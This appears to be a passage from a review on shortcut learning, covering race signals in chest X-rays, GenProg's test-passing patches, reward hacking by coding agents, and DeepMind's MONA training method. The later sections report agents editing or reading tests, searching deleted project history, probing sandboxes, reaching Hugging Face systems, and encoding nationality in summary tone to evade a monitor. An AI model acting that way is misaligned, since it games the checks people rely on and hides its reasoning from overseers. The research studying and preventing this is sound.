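Later researchers traced part of the signal to the way hospitals take and process images. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether the signal lay in the shades of grey rather than in physical structure. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), Burns's team could identify race from the number of pixels of each shade. Gichoya's team had found no signal in average brightness, so these counts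 apparently carry information that an average loses.

Sutariya and Petersen also cite a 2024 article in which Lotter found that technical settings, such as the view position (the direction from which the machine images the patient), contribute heavily to race recognition. Lotter reported that mitigating these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to miss disease more often in some groups. His finding is compatible with the single-hospital results because imaging also varies within a hospital. For example, staff use portable machines for patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

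The signal also varies between types of image. In ultrasound videos of the heart, networks predicted age and sex well but race poorly, especially at other institutions. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* attributes their limited success with race to known confounders, which are other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that in magnetic resonance images of the heart, networks relied mainly on areas outside the heart, and that cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced race recognition almost to chance.

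Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided refried beans or beer, habits that cannot be seen in a knee. Medical Independent (2025) gives the AUCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers said the networks had not found anything about beans or beer in the knee, but they also ruled out chance. Differences in X-ray equipment are one likely source of the signal. If people at one clinic drink less beer than people at another, a network that recognises the clinic's machine can predict who avoids beer. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

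### Whether diagnostic models rely on race

Researchers can show that an image carries a signal by training a network to predict it and testing that network on new patients, but showing that a diagnostic model relies on the signal requires further tests. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* lists three suitable methods: manipulating the cue under controlled conditions, breaking its link with the label, and comparing the same biological content under different imaging conditions. Zech's team used the second method when they varied the rate of pneumonia at each hospital. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a 2026 review, reports a similar test of a hip fracture model, whose performance collapsed once researchers balanced the confounders.

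The evidence about race is weaker. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze its parameters and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. This layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. They concluded that diagnostic models are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions. But the test only shows that the features contain information about race, since the new layer can use information that the original diagnostic layer did not.

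Sutariya and Petersen report that, in a 2023 comparison by Ben Glocker and colleagues, single-disease models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Training on disease had therefore added little or no information about race. A model could still use the race information that was already there, so the comparison weakens the case that disease models rely on race but does not rule it out.

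Unequal performance across racial groups does not prove that a model relies on race. Other researchers had found that standard models underdiagnose Black patients, and Gichoya and colleagues inferred that models appear to use race to produce different outcomes, but their own study did not establish any new disparities. According to Sutariya and Petersen, such gaps tend to disappear after researchers control for age, sex, disease distribution and other confounders.

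*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compares a large chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists. The model encoded race far better than the radiologists could recognise it, and it had larger gaps in diagnosis between groups. This supports the claim that experts largely cannot see the signal, but does not show that the signal causes the gaps. A method called shortcut testing goes further by measuring whether models treat groups less equally when they encode an attribute more strongly. *RoentMod* (2026) presents software that adds a disease to a healthy X-ray. When it did so, existing models also raised their predictions for diseases it had not added. This suggests that the models rely on the wrong cues, though some of the rise may be reasonable where diseases look alike.

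As of 2026, researchers have direct evidence that some diagnostic models rely on which hospital an X-ray came from. They have also shown clearly that chest X-rays contain information about a patient's race, but how much diagnostic models use it remains uncertain.

### Finding unlisted signals beforehand

A designer who suspects a particular signal can test for it before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one named property, such as sharpness. If a sharpness detector can separate images of COVID-19 patients from other images, the two sets differ in sharpness, and a diagnostic model could use that difference as a shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

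A negative result shows only that one test failed to find the signal. Two years before Gichoya's paper, Jabbour and colleagues tried to predict race, sex and other attributes from chest X-rays in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020). They predicted sex almost perfectly, but their AUC for race was only 0.66, on X-rays of 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that training on other collections first may have lowered that score. A designer who trusted it would have concluded that chest X-rays carry little information about race.

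Someone also has to think of each property to test for, and few people would think of beer drinking. The list of properties that models can detect keeps growing, and not only from images. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn to predict race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

Masking can expose shortcuts that nobody has identified. If a model can still diagnose lung disease with the lungs hidden, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports strong evidence of this for chest X-rays, but the performance scores for glaucoma, an eye disease, showed no sign of a shortcut. A heat map cannot rule out a shortcut, because a model may use the wrong feature within the correct area.

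Testing at new hospitals can also reveal shortcuts nobody has identified, if the cue's link to disease is different there. Zech and colleagues warn that some cues reflect common medical practice. If hospitals everywhere use portable machines for their sickest patients, a model that recognises those machines may pass every external test and still be of little use to a doctor.

### Removing signals and the cost of removal

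Once designers have identified a signal, the simplest way to try to stop a model from using it is to rebalance the training data so that the signal no longer predicts the diagnosis. Zech's equal-rate group did this for the hospital signal, much as Ellefsen's study did by randomising the order of food and poison. The model trained on the equal-rate group had an AUC 0.16 lower at the two training hospitals than the model trained on the most unequal group, but 0.09 higher in Indiana. A designer who saw only the drop at the training hospitals would have concluded that the model had become worse at diagnosis, when it had lost a shortcut.

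Another method changes the objective. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions, including adversarial training. In this version, one classifier predicts the disease from the network's internal features and another predicts the unwanted signal, or confounder. The network adjusts its features to minimise

error on the disease − *λ* × error on the confounder

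while the second classifier tries to reduce its own error. The number *λ* sets the weight given to removing the signal. If the second classifier cannot beat chance however well it trains, the features no longer carry the signal in a form it can use. Müller and Berens found that such methods improved performance when the training data contained strong false correlations, and that the best results came from combining them with rebalancing.

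All the methods compared need training images labelled for the confounder. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) report in *MIMM-X* that they removed several false correlations at once, but a longer list of named signals still omits those nobody has thought of. The designer gains property-level foresight about each named signal, as far as the tests can detect it.

Cropping and masking do not require anyone to identify each signal, because they discard part of the image and any signals in it. Sutariya and Petersen trained disease models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, which served as the new hospital. They then measured how well a new final layer could predict race from the models' features.

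| Image preparation | Race AUC, training source | Race AUC, new hospital | Disease AUC, training source | Disease AUC, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking everything except the lungs and a margin | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping to a rectangle around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Adjusting local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

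Masking reduced race recognition most at the new hospital, but it also lowered diagnostic AUC there by 0.046. Cropping barely lowered diagnostic AUC, and Sutariya and Petersen recommend it, but it did not reduce race recognition at the training source. The team used CheXpert only for testing, so the lower race recognition there may mean that the learned link between features and race transferred less well, rather than that the features had lost the information.

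Even without extra preparation, Sutariya and Petersen obtained a race AUC of 0.639, far below Banerjee and colleagues' 0.86. They had already adopted precautions from earlier research, including using only frontal views and randomly varying the training images. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much these precautions helped.

Removing a signal does not always eliminate unequal performance. In the heart study, cropping the images almost eliminated race recognition, but training on the cropped images only reduced racial bias. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* adds that forcing a model to ignore an attribute can suppress medically important differences.

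The benefits may also fail to carry over to other hospitals. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that removing demographic shortcuts made models fairer on data like their training data while maintaining performance, but the fairness did not transfer to data from elsewhere. Zhang therefore advised hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Local training avoids moving a model to a new hospital, but it does not remove shortcuts within a hospital's own data, such as the inverted shades in X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department.

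## Language-model agents that exploit their graders

A computer program under test can sometimes change the answers its designer scores it against, because it may run on the same machine as the tests. An X-ray classifier cannot change its labels, although it can exploit any signal in its images. Researchers who used evolution to repair software ran into this kind of tampering more than ten years before language models began to do it.

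### Evolved repairs that passed the tests

Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, look back on GenProg, a tool they introduced in 2009 to evolve patches for faulty programs. A user gives GenProg a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. GenProg randomly deletes, copies or moves lines of code and scores each version by how many tests it passes. It stops when a version passes them all.

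MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked that the program's output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer 2013), a lecture by one of GenProg's creators, describes other tests that compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One evolved program deleted the file and produced no output. Lehman and colleagues add that, with the file gone, the scoring program gave full marks to the other candidates too. The researchers also limited the processor time candidates could use, to stop programs that would run for ever. GenProg then produced programs that slept for ever, because sleeping does not count as processor time.

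Another of Weimer's examples is a small web server with a security hole in the part that accepts data from users. GenProg closed the hole by removing that part, which none of the five tests used. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

*Astor* (2018) and *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) both cite a 2015 study in which Qi and colleagues examined patches from GenProg and two similar tools. Most of the patches avoided the bug by deleting functionality. Between 92% and 98% overfitted the tests, meaning they passed the tests but were not correct general fixes.

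Deletion is sometimes harmless, however. GenProg repaired OpenLDAP, a directory server, by removing a faulty loop. Removing the loop also limited the tag numbers on requests to a maximum of 127, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so in practice this unplanned repair worked just as the developers' own fix did.

GenProg relies on tests because developers routinely write them, whereas formal specifications are rare. But tests cover only part of what a program should do. Le Goues and colleagues point out that some program can always satisfy a partial specification without meeting the full one. For example, one could change a correct program's answer for a single input that no test uses.

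### How coding agents learn from tests

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with software tools. It reads a task, issues a command and uses the result to choose what to do next. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train such agents to write software, and automatic tests determine the reward.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers usually build the training tasks. They find a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public software project and restore the version from before the fix. The agent receives this version and a description of the bug. Developers then run tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and the agent earns the reward if its version passes. No person has to judge the work, so developers can train on thousands of tasks.

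Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, give a recent example. They began with 11,086 tasks, including 4,772 in code repair, and had the agent attempt each chosen task eight times. Their method encourages or discourages each attempt according to its advantage, which is

advantage = its own reward − average reward of the other seven attempts

Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. If seven honest attempts fail and one passes by cheating, the cheat's advantage is 1 and each honest attempt's is −1/7, so training makes the cheat more likely and the honest approaches less likely. On a task where honest attempts usually pass, a cheat gains no more than an honest pass does. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the agent can hardly ever solve honestly.

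The choice of tasks can add to this. Zhang and colleagues spend most of their sampling budget on tasks that the agent has solved at least once. Within each type of task, they weight these by

weight = exp[−(*p* − 0.25)² / (2 × 0.25²)]

where *p* is the share of recent attempts that passed. The aim is to turn occasional successes into reliable ones. A task with one pass in eight has a weight of 0.88, and a task that the agent always solves has a weight of 0.01. If the one pass in eight was a cheat, the agent would practise that task about 80 times as often as the one it had mastered. This is a hypothetical case, not one of their results, but it shows how a sensible rule could help to spread a cheat that the tests do not detect.

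An agent can pass the tests without solving the task in several ways. Gui lists changing or deleting tests, tailoring the program to the test inputs, and stopping early with a false signal of success. The agent may also find the original fix in the project's files. Developers usually copy a project's whole history and then reset the project to an earlier date, and a careless reset leaves the fix in place.

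### Measured rates of cheating

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cheating by o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had designed its tasks to resist cheating and tested them on people and agents. Even so, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder.

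On many tasks o3 could recognise that it was cheating. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat had almost no effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that on one task METR found o3 cheating in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the rise amounts to three runs and may be due to chance.

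METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. On an older model's runs, both methods found the same two cases, reading the transcripts found two more, and inspecting high scores found one more. Since each method missed some cases, METR warns that its totals may be much too low.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easy to detect by setting programming tasks that agents could not pass honestly. They altered existing tests to contradict the written description of the task, so any program that passes must violate the description. If the description implies that the answer is 4, for example, an altered test may require 5. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer. The agents could read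 and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, but the researchers told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large software projects. On one-off versions of short programming puzzles, it passed 2.9%. None of these tasks could be passed honestly, so the figures do not measure how often a model cheats in ordinary work.

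The wording of the instructions mattered far more here than in METR's test. On conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task and call for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell much less. Zhong and colleagues' instructions may have worked better than METR's because they gave the agents something else to do, while METR mostly told o3 what to avoid.

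*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that an agent could complete honestly, such as preparing data, tracing a fault through logs or making a program faster. The prompt did not mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman left weaknesses in the tasks that public benchmarks often have, including useful files beside the input data, and wrote rules to flag exploits in each run's record. Each task also had a harder version, with more work but no new opportunities to cheat. For seven of the models, the table gives the share of runs with an exploit.

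| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. Their developer then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence interval for the exploit rate is 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. All of their later training differed, as Thaman acknowledges, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. The smallest figures may also be unreliable. Thaman scored at most about 60 separate steps in each of four task families, besides some longer chains, so a single exploit should give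 a rate above 1%, yet the paper reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in every family. Even if these figures are somewhat wrong, the gap between V3 and R1-Zero is large.

Agents also cheated more often when they had to complete several steps in a row, and the rate rose sharply in chains of five. The fifth step was the first whose result the agent could not check for itself. Thaman takes this as a sign that agents turn to shortcuts when they cannot verify honest work.

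Gui tested nine newer models on 20 hard bugs from three large software projects, running each model three times on each bug. He had removed the original fixes from the project history and blocked access to the internet. Nearly every model still tried to recover an answer. Some searched the project's history for later versions, some looked for deleted material in the raw storage beneath it, and some searched the rest of the disk or tested the limits of the sandbox, the closed environment they ran in. The models rarely tried this on the easiest bugs. Gui counted attempts, none of which could succeed, so his results cannot be compared with the rates of successful cheating in *ImpossibleBench*.

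Some of what Gui counted may have been ordinary work. He accepts this for one bug in a build system, where an engineer would naturally look at the installed packages. The same could apply to another task, in which one package depended on the wrong version of another. The agents could read files but not change them, so they could not test a fix and may have had more reason to look elsewhere. Repeated attempts to find a fix in deleted history are harder to explain as ordinary work.

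Cheating can make a model's capability hard to measure. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

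### Foreseeing a kind and foreseeing an instance

A designer can foresee a kind of exploit, such as an agent interfering with its tests, without foreseeing the specific instance, which would require knowing which part of the tests the agent will interfere with and how. Foreseeing the kind is easier, but it gives property-level foresight only if the designer can also keep that kind of exploit out of every accepted solution.

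The reported exploits fall into a few kinds, several of which GenProg had already produced.

| Kind | GenProg | Language-model agents | What designers of the agent tests foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with tests, scoring or reference answers | Deleted the correct answers | METR, Zhong and colleagues, Thaman | The kind; METR missed particular instances |
| Finding the answer instead of working it out | None described | METR, Thaman, Gui | The kind; Gui also foresaw the main hiding places |
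| Fitting only the visible tests | Removed an untested function | Zhong and colleagues, Thaman | The kind |
| Satisfying a weak check | Returned an empty list | Thaman | The kind |
| Distorting a measurement of time | Slept to avoid the limit | METR | Probably the kind, but not the instance |
| Skipping required steps | None described | Thaman | The kind |

GenProg's developers had foreseen few of these. They had expected some candidates to loop forever during a test and had guarded against it. But they had not expected endless loops during compilation, which can happen with programs that take part in their own compilation.

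By 2013 Weimer was recommending general questions to ask about any test, such as whether an empty program, or one that always crashed, could pass it. In one real case, a crash had counted as a pass because two pieces of testing software interpreted an error code differently. A designer who asks Weimer's questions can run a program that crashes and see what score it gets, without having to guess how a crash might come to count as success.

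Anyone could have worked out beforehand the kinds of cheating possible on the conflicting tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, where two tests call the same function with the same input but require different answers. Both tests can pass only if something changes the tests or the software that runs them, if the function gives different answers to the two calls, or if it returns something that counts as equal to both answers. The four types of cheating that Zhong and colleagues found all fit this list. Agents edited the tests, kept a record of earlier calls, recognised which test was running, or changed what counted as equal. But the designers could not have worked out in the same way which type a given model would choose. On these tasks, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four types more than 14%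 of the time.

The instructions forbade only editing the tests, so the other three types of cheating are nearest unblocked strategies, like the substitutes that evolution found after a patch. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, they stopped the edits but not the other types. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, because an agent can't easily tailor its work to a test it can't see. Hiding them also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, where agents had used the tests to find their own mistakes.

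Thaman combined several general measures, including stricter scoring, protected files and less access to material alongside the task. Together, these measures reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. He did not have to predict any particular exploit, but he chose the measures with known kinds of exploit in mind, and he expects that more capable models may find subtler ones.

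Gui's sandbox blocked every attempt he recorded, so he could know that no agent had copied the original fix from the project's later history, but he could not stop the agents from looking for it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

It is hard to tell from these studies whether agents ever use a kind of exploit that nobody has thought of. Thaman's rules can flag only what he wrote them to flag. He checked 50 runs that the rules had passed as clean and found no missed exploits, but with so small a sample, the true share of runs with missed exploits could still be as high as about 6%, which is more than the exploit rate he measured for most of his models. *ImpossibleBench* is better suited to the question because it counts every pass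 as a cheat, whatever the method, and it found nothing beyond the four types. METR's inspection of high scores could also have revealed a new kind of exploit, but METR reports only surprising instances of familiar kinds, such as taking an answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

Designers can also search for exploits before an agent is given the task. For *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) built 20 tasks in which an agent must repair a faulty online service. Before release, they had other agents try to cheat on each task and fixed the flaws those agents found. They also confirmed that a correct repair passed and that doing nothing failed, which is close to Weimer's question about the empty program. After each repair, their checks restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, and measure how well the system handles new traffic. These checks reject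 repairs that only silence an alarm, whatever method the agent used. The adversarial agents give less assurance, because they can reveal only the exploits they find.

### Learned shortcuts and ingenuity

Gui maintains that the search for hidden answers is a "learned shortcut", which models acquired in training environments that leaked the answer, and not a sign of intelligence. If agents repeat what worked in training, a designer can predict what they will try by examining the training environments. But a clean training environment offers less protection if agents work out new exploits as they go.

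Several findings support Gui. Different models used similar sequences of commands, and they kept searching where there was nothing to find. METR saw the same with o3, which often tried to read the answers to a programming contest although the task contained none. METR thought o3 might have learned this by cheating in training. Agents get no reward for their scores in METR's tests, so their behaviour there reflects earlier training. Leaks of this type do exist, as other researchers have reported agents reading later fixes in SWE-bench itself. The contrast between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero also fits, as do Thaman's comparisons within other companies. For example, GPT-4o exploited 0.9% of tasks, while four other OpenAI models that relied more heavily on reinforcement learning exploited 6.8% to 11.8%.

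Gui did not train any models, so none of this settles the matter. A direct test would train one copy of a model in environments that leak answers and another in environments that do not, then compare them on the same new tasks. Similar behaviour in different models could also come from similar text in their initial training, much of which discusses version control and benchmarks. Looking for an existing fix is also what a sensible programmer does at work.

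In one of Gui's own transcripts, an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash inferred that it was probably in a benchmark, recalled that people often build benchmarks by resetting a project to an earlier date, and concluded that the fix might still be on the disk. It then checked one possible location after another. It may well have learned in training to look for a leaked answer, but it adapted the search to its surroundings. The evidence that it learned this kind of exploit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it learned this particular one. A designer who studied the training environments might have predicted that the agent would look for the fix, but would have had more trouble predicting where.

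Some models hardly cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no flagged exploits on Thaman's standard tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempt in Gui's study apart from searching installed packages, which he considers normal. Opus 4.5 also completed the largest share of Thaman's tasks, 88.5%, just ahead of o3, which cheated in 11.8% of runs. A model can evidently become very capable without cheating often.

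A true exploit rate of up to 1.3% could still have produced these zeros in Thaman's sample. Both models had a few exploits on the harder tasks. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but none of the 13 models had a lower exploit rate on the harder versions. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.1, cheated on about half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Thaman did not test whether the newer models would cheat when they had no honest way to pass.

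A cheating rate of zero can also mean that a model has learned to avoid only the cheating that its developers can detect. METR warns that this may happen if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it, and suggests correcting the scoring program instead. Zhong and colleagues found that language models monitoring the agents' transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. If developers used such monitors in training, 35% to 58% of successful cheats on the larger tasks would still earn the full reward.

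## Training on steps an overseer approves in advance

Hidden tests and protected files stop some kinds of cheating, but ordinary reinforcement learning still rewards an agent for any plan that ends in a high score. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to change what training rewards, so that an agent learns only plans a person can judge beforehand. They call their method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Other researchers give overseers better tools so that they can evaluate more plans, whereas this method is meant to keep the agent to plans that people can already evaluate.

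### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents his proposal using a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead take the action it expected to produce the best outcome, whether or not Hugh could see why.

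Christiano conceded that an optimal agent could use consequences that Hugh, the overseer, cannot anticipate. Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* lists a related objection he had encountered, that approval-directed decisions are never better than the overseer's judgement. He thought an agent could both seek approval and learn people's goals, so designers need not choose between the two approaches.

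### What each method rewards

An agent in reinforcement learning acts in steps, and the environment responds after each one. Let *r*ᵢ be the reward for step *i* and *n* the last step. The discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

E[*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + … + *γ*ⁿ⁻ⁱ*r*ₙ]

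where E stands for the expected value. A step therefore gets credit for everything that follows from it, including payoffs that no overseer understands. MONA trains the agent to maximise

*I*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

Here *I*ᵢ is the step's own immediate reward, and *A*ᵢ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the step will be later. The rewards for later steps do not appear. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only through steps that the overseer expects to be worthwhile. The overseer may take weeks to decide, ask the agent for an explanation or commission research. The only restriction is that the overseer must not base the approval on what actually happened after the step.

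A two-step example with invented numbers shows the difference. An agent first writes tests for a programming problem, which an overseer rates, and then writes a program. Its score is the share of its own tests that the program passes. The agent can write thorough tests, of which its best program passes 60%. Or it can write trivial tests whose answer is always 0, and pass them all with a program that always returns 0. The overseer does not see the trick but finds the trivial tests a little odd.

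| First step | Overseer's rating | Later score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

With no discount, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests, because their total rating is higher (1.7 against 1.5). MONA compares only the ratings at the first step, so it favours the thorough tests. At the second step, the agent has to write a program that passes them.

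Under ordinary training, the overseer would have to rate the trivial tests more than 0.4 below the thorough ones to discourage the trick, which requires knowing roughly how much reward the trick will bring later. Under MONA, the overseer only has to rate the thorough tests higher. If the overseer rated both sets 0.9, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either, and if the overseer rated the trivial tests higher, the agent would learn to write them.

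### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step exploit as one that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They built three environments with such exploits. In two of them, the agent was Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each task had two steps. Both training methods used the same rewards, so they differed only in whether the first step got credit for the second step's reward.

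The first environment is a real version of the example above. The agent wrote ten tests for a short Python problem, and a separate copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not how much of the problem the tests covered. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, an agent asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. Later, agents settled on repeating one test and writing programs that returned a constant. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse programs, judged on tests the researchers had held back. Agents trained with MONA also tried trivial tests during training but did not adopt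 them.

In the second environment, the agent assessed invented loan applications. The data always marked Welsh applicants for acceptance and English ones for rejection, while the applicant's cash flow gave the right answer only 70% of the time. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality. The agent first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. It then made a decision from the summary alone, earning 1 if it matched the data and losing 1 if it did not. The best average score without using nationality is

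0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

With ordinary training, agents scored nearly perfectly while the monitor found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the scores fell sharply, which is strong evidence that the agents were using nationality. They conveyed it through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, one summary mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with the same finances, the summary included a warning that the margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. Agents trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

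In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded references to nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out of the summary and conveyed it through tone, so the penalty had not caused the hiding. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid based on a 2015 puzzle by Stuart Armstrong. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box that goes in, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. The exploit is to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. To calculate the approval, the researchers trained a separate agent to deliver only one box, then worked out how much reward it could expect from each position. Blocking the camera would not help that agent,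 so the step earned no extra approval.

With MONA, the agent delivered one box. When the researchers gave each move credit for more of the moves that followed, the exploit appeared from some starting positions and eventually became the agent's usual behaviour. If blocking the camera required more boxes, they could extend the credit further before the exploit appeared. They acknowledge that a designer will not normally know how many steps an exploit takes, and so has to guess cautiously.

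*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a version that used neural networks. After ordinary training, agents used the exploit 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. After MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath took these figures from data released by the DeepMind team and did not repeat the full training, so they are a check on the reported result, not an independent replication. In another test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that began by always using the exploit unlearned it under MONA, which shows that the method does more than steer agents away from trying an exploit in the first place.

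A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

In the three successful environments, the overseer could not recognise the exploit, but the researchers had planned for it. They did not have to foresee how an agent would carry it out, and the agents seem to have discovered for themselves how to signal through the tone of the loan summaries. The experiments are good evidence that an overseer need not detect an exploit to prevent it, but weaker evidence about kinds of exploit that nobody has imagined. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, said on Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations,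 and accepted that nobody would build a coding agent the way their experiment did.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA failed when approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a second model, which they kept fixed during training, and based approval on that model's decision. The exploit returned, even though the agent got credit for only one step at a time. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the second model to the profitable decision.

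Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways an overseer can decide whether to approve a step. At the safest end, the overseer asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. At the other end, the overseer carries out the whole plan and sees what reward it earns, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues usually favour a method close to the safe end, in which the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues the task.

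Asking a better forecaster can reintroduce the problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a loan summary contains clues about nationality and correctly predict that it will score highly. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

Filan, drawing on objections that the AI researcher Richard Ngo published in 2020, argued that the danger arises when the overseer only partly understands a step. If the overseer cannot see that an exploit leads to a high reward, they will not approve it, and if they see exactly how it does so, they can reject it. But they may correctly predict a good result without foreseeing the bad means of reaching it. For example, an AI might propose a company structure that will plainly make money, but only through misconduct that the overseer does not think of. Lindner agreed that approval could fail in this way but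 thought such cases unlikely when people imagine the consequences for themselves, a judgement that none of the experiments tested.

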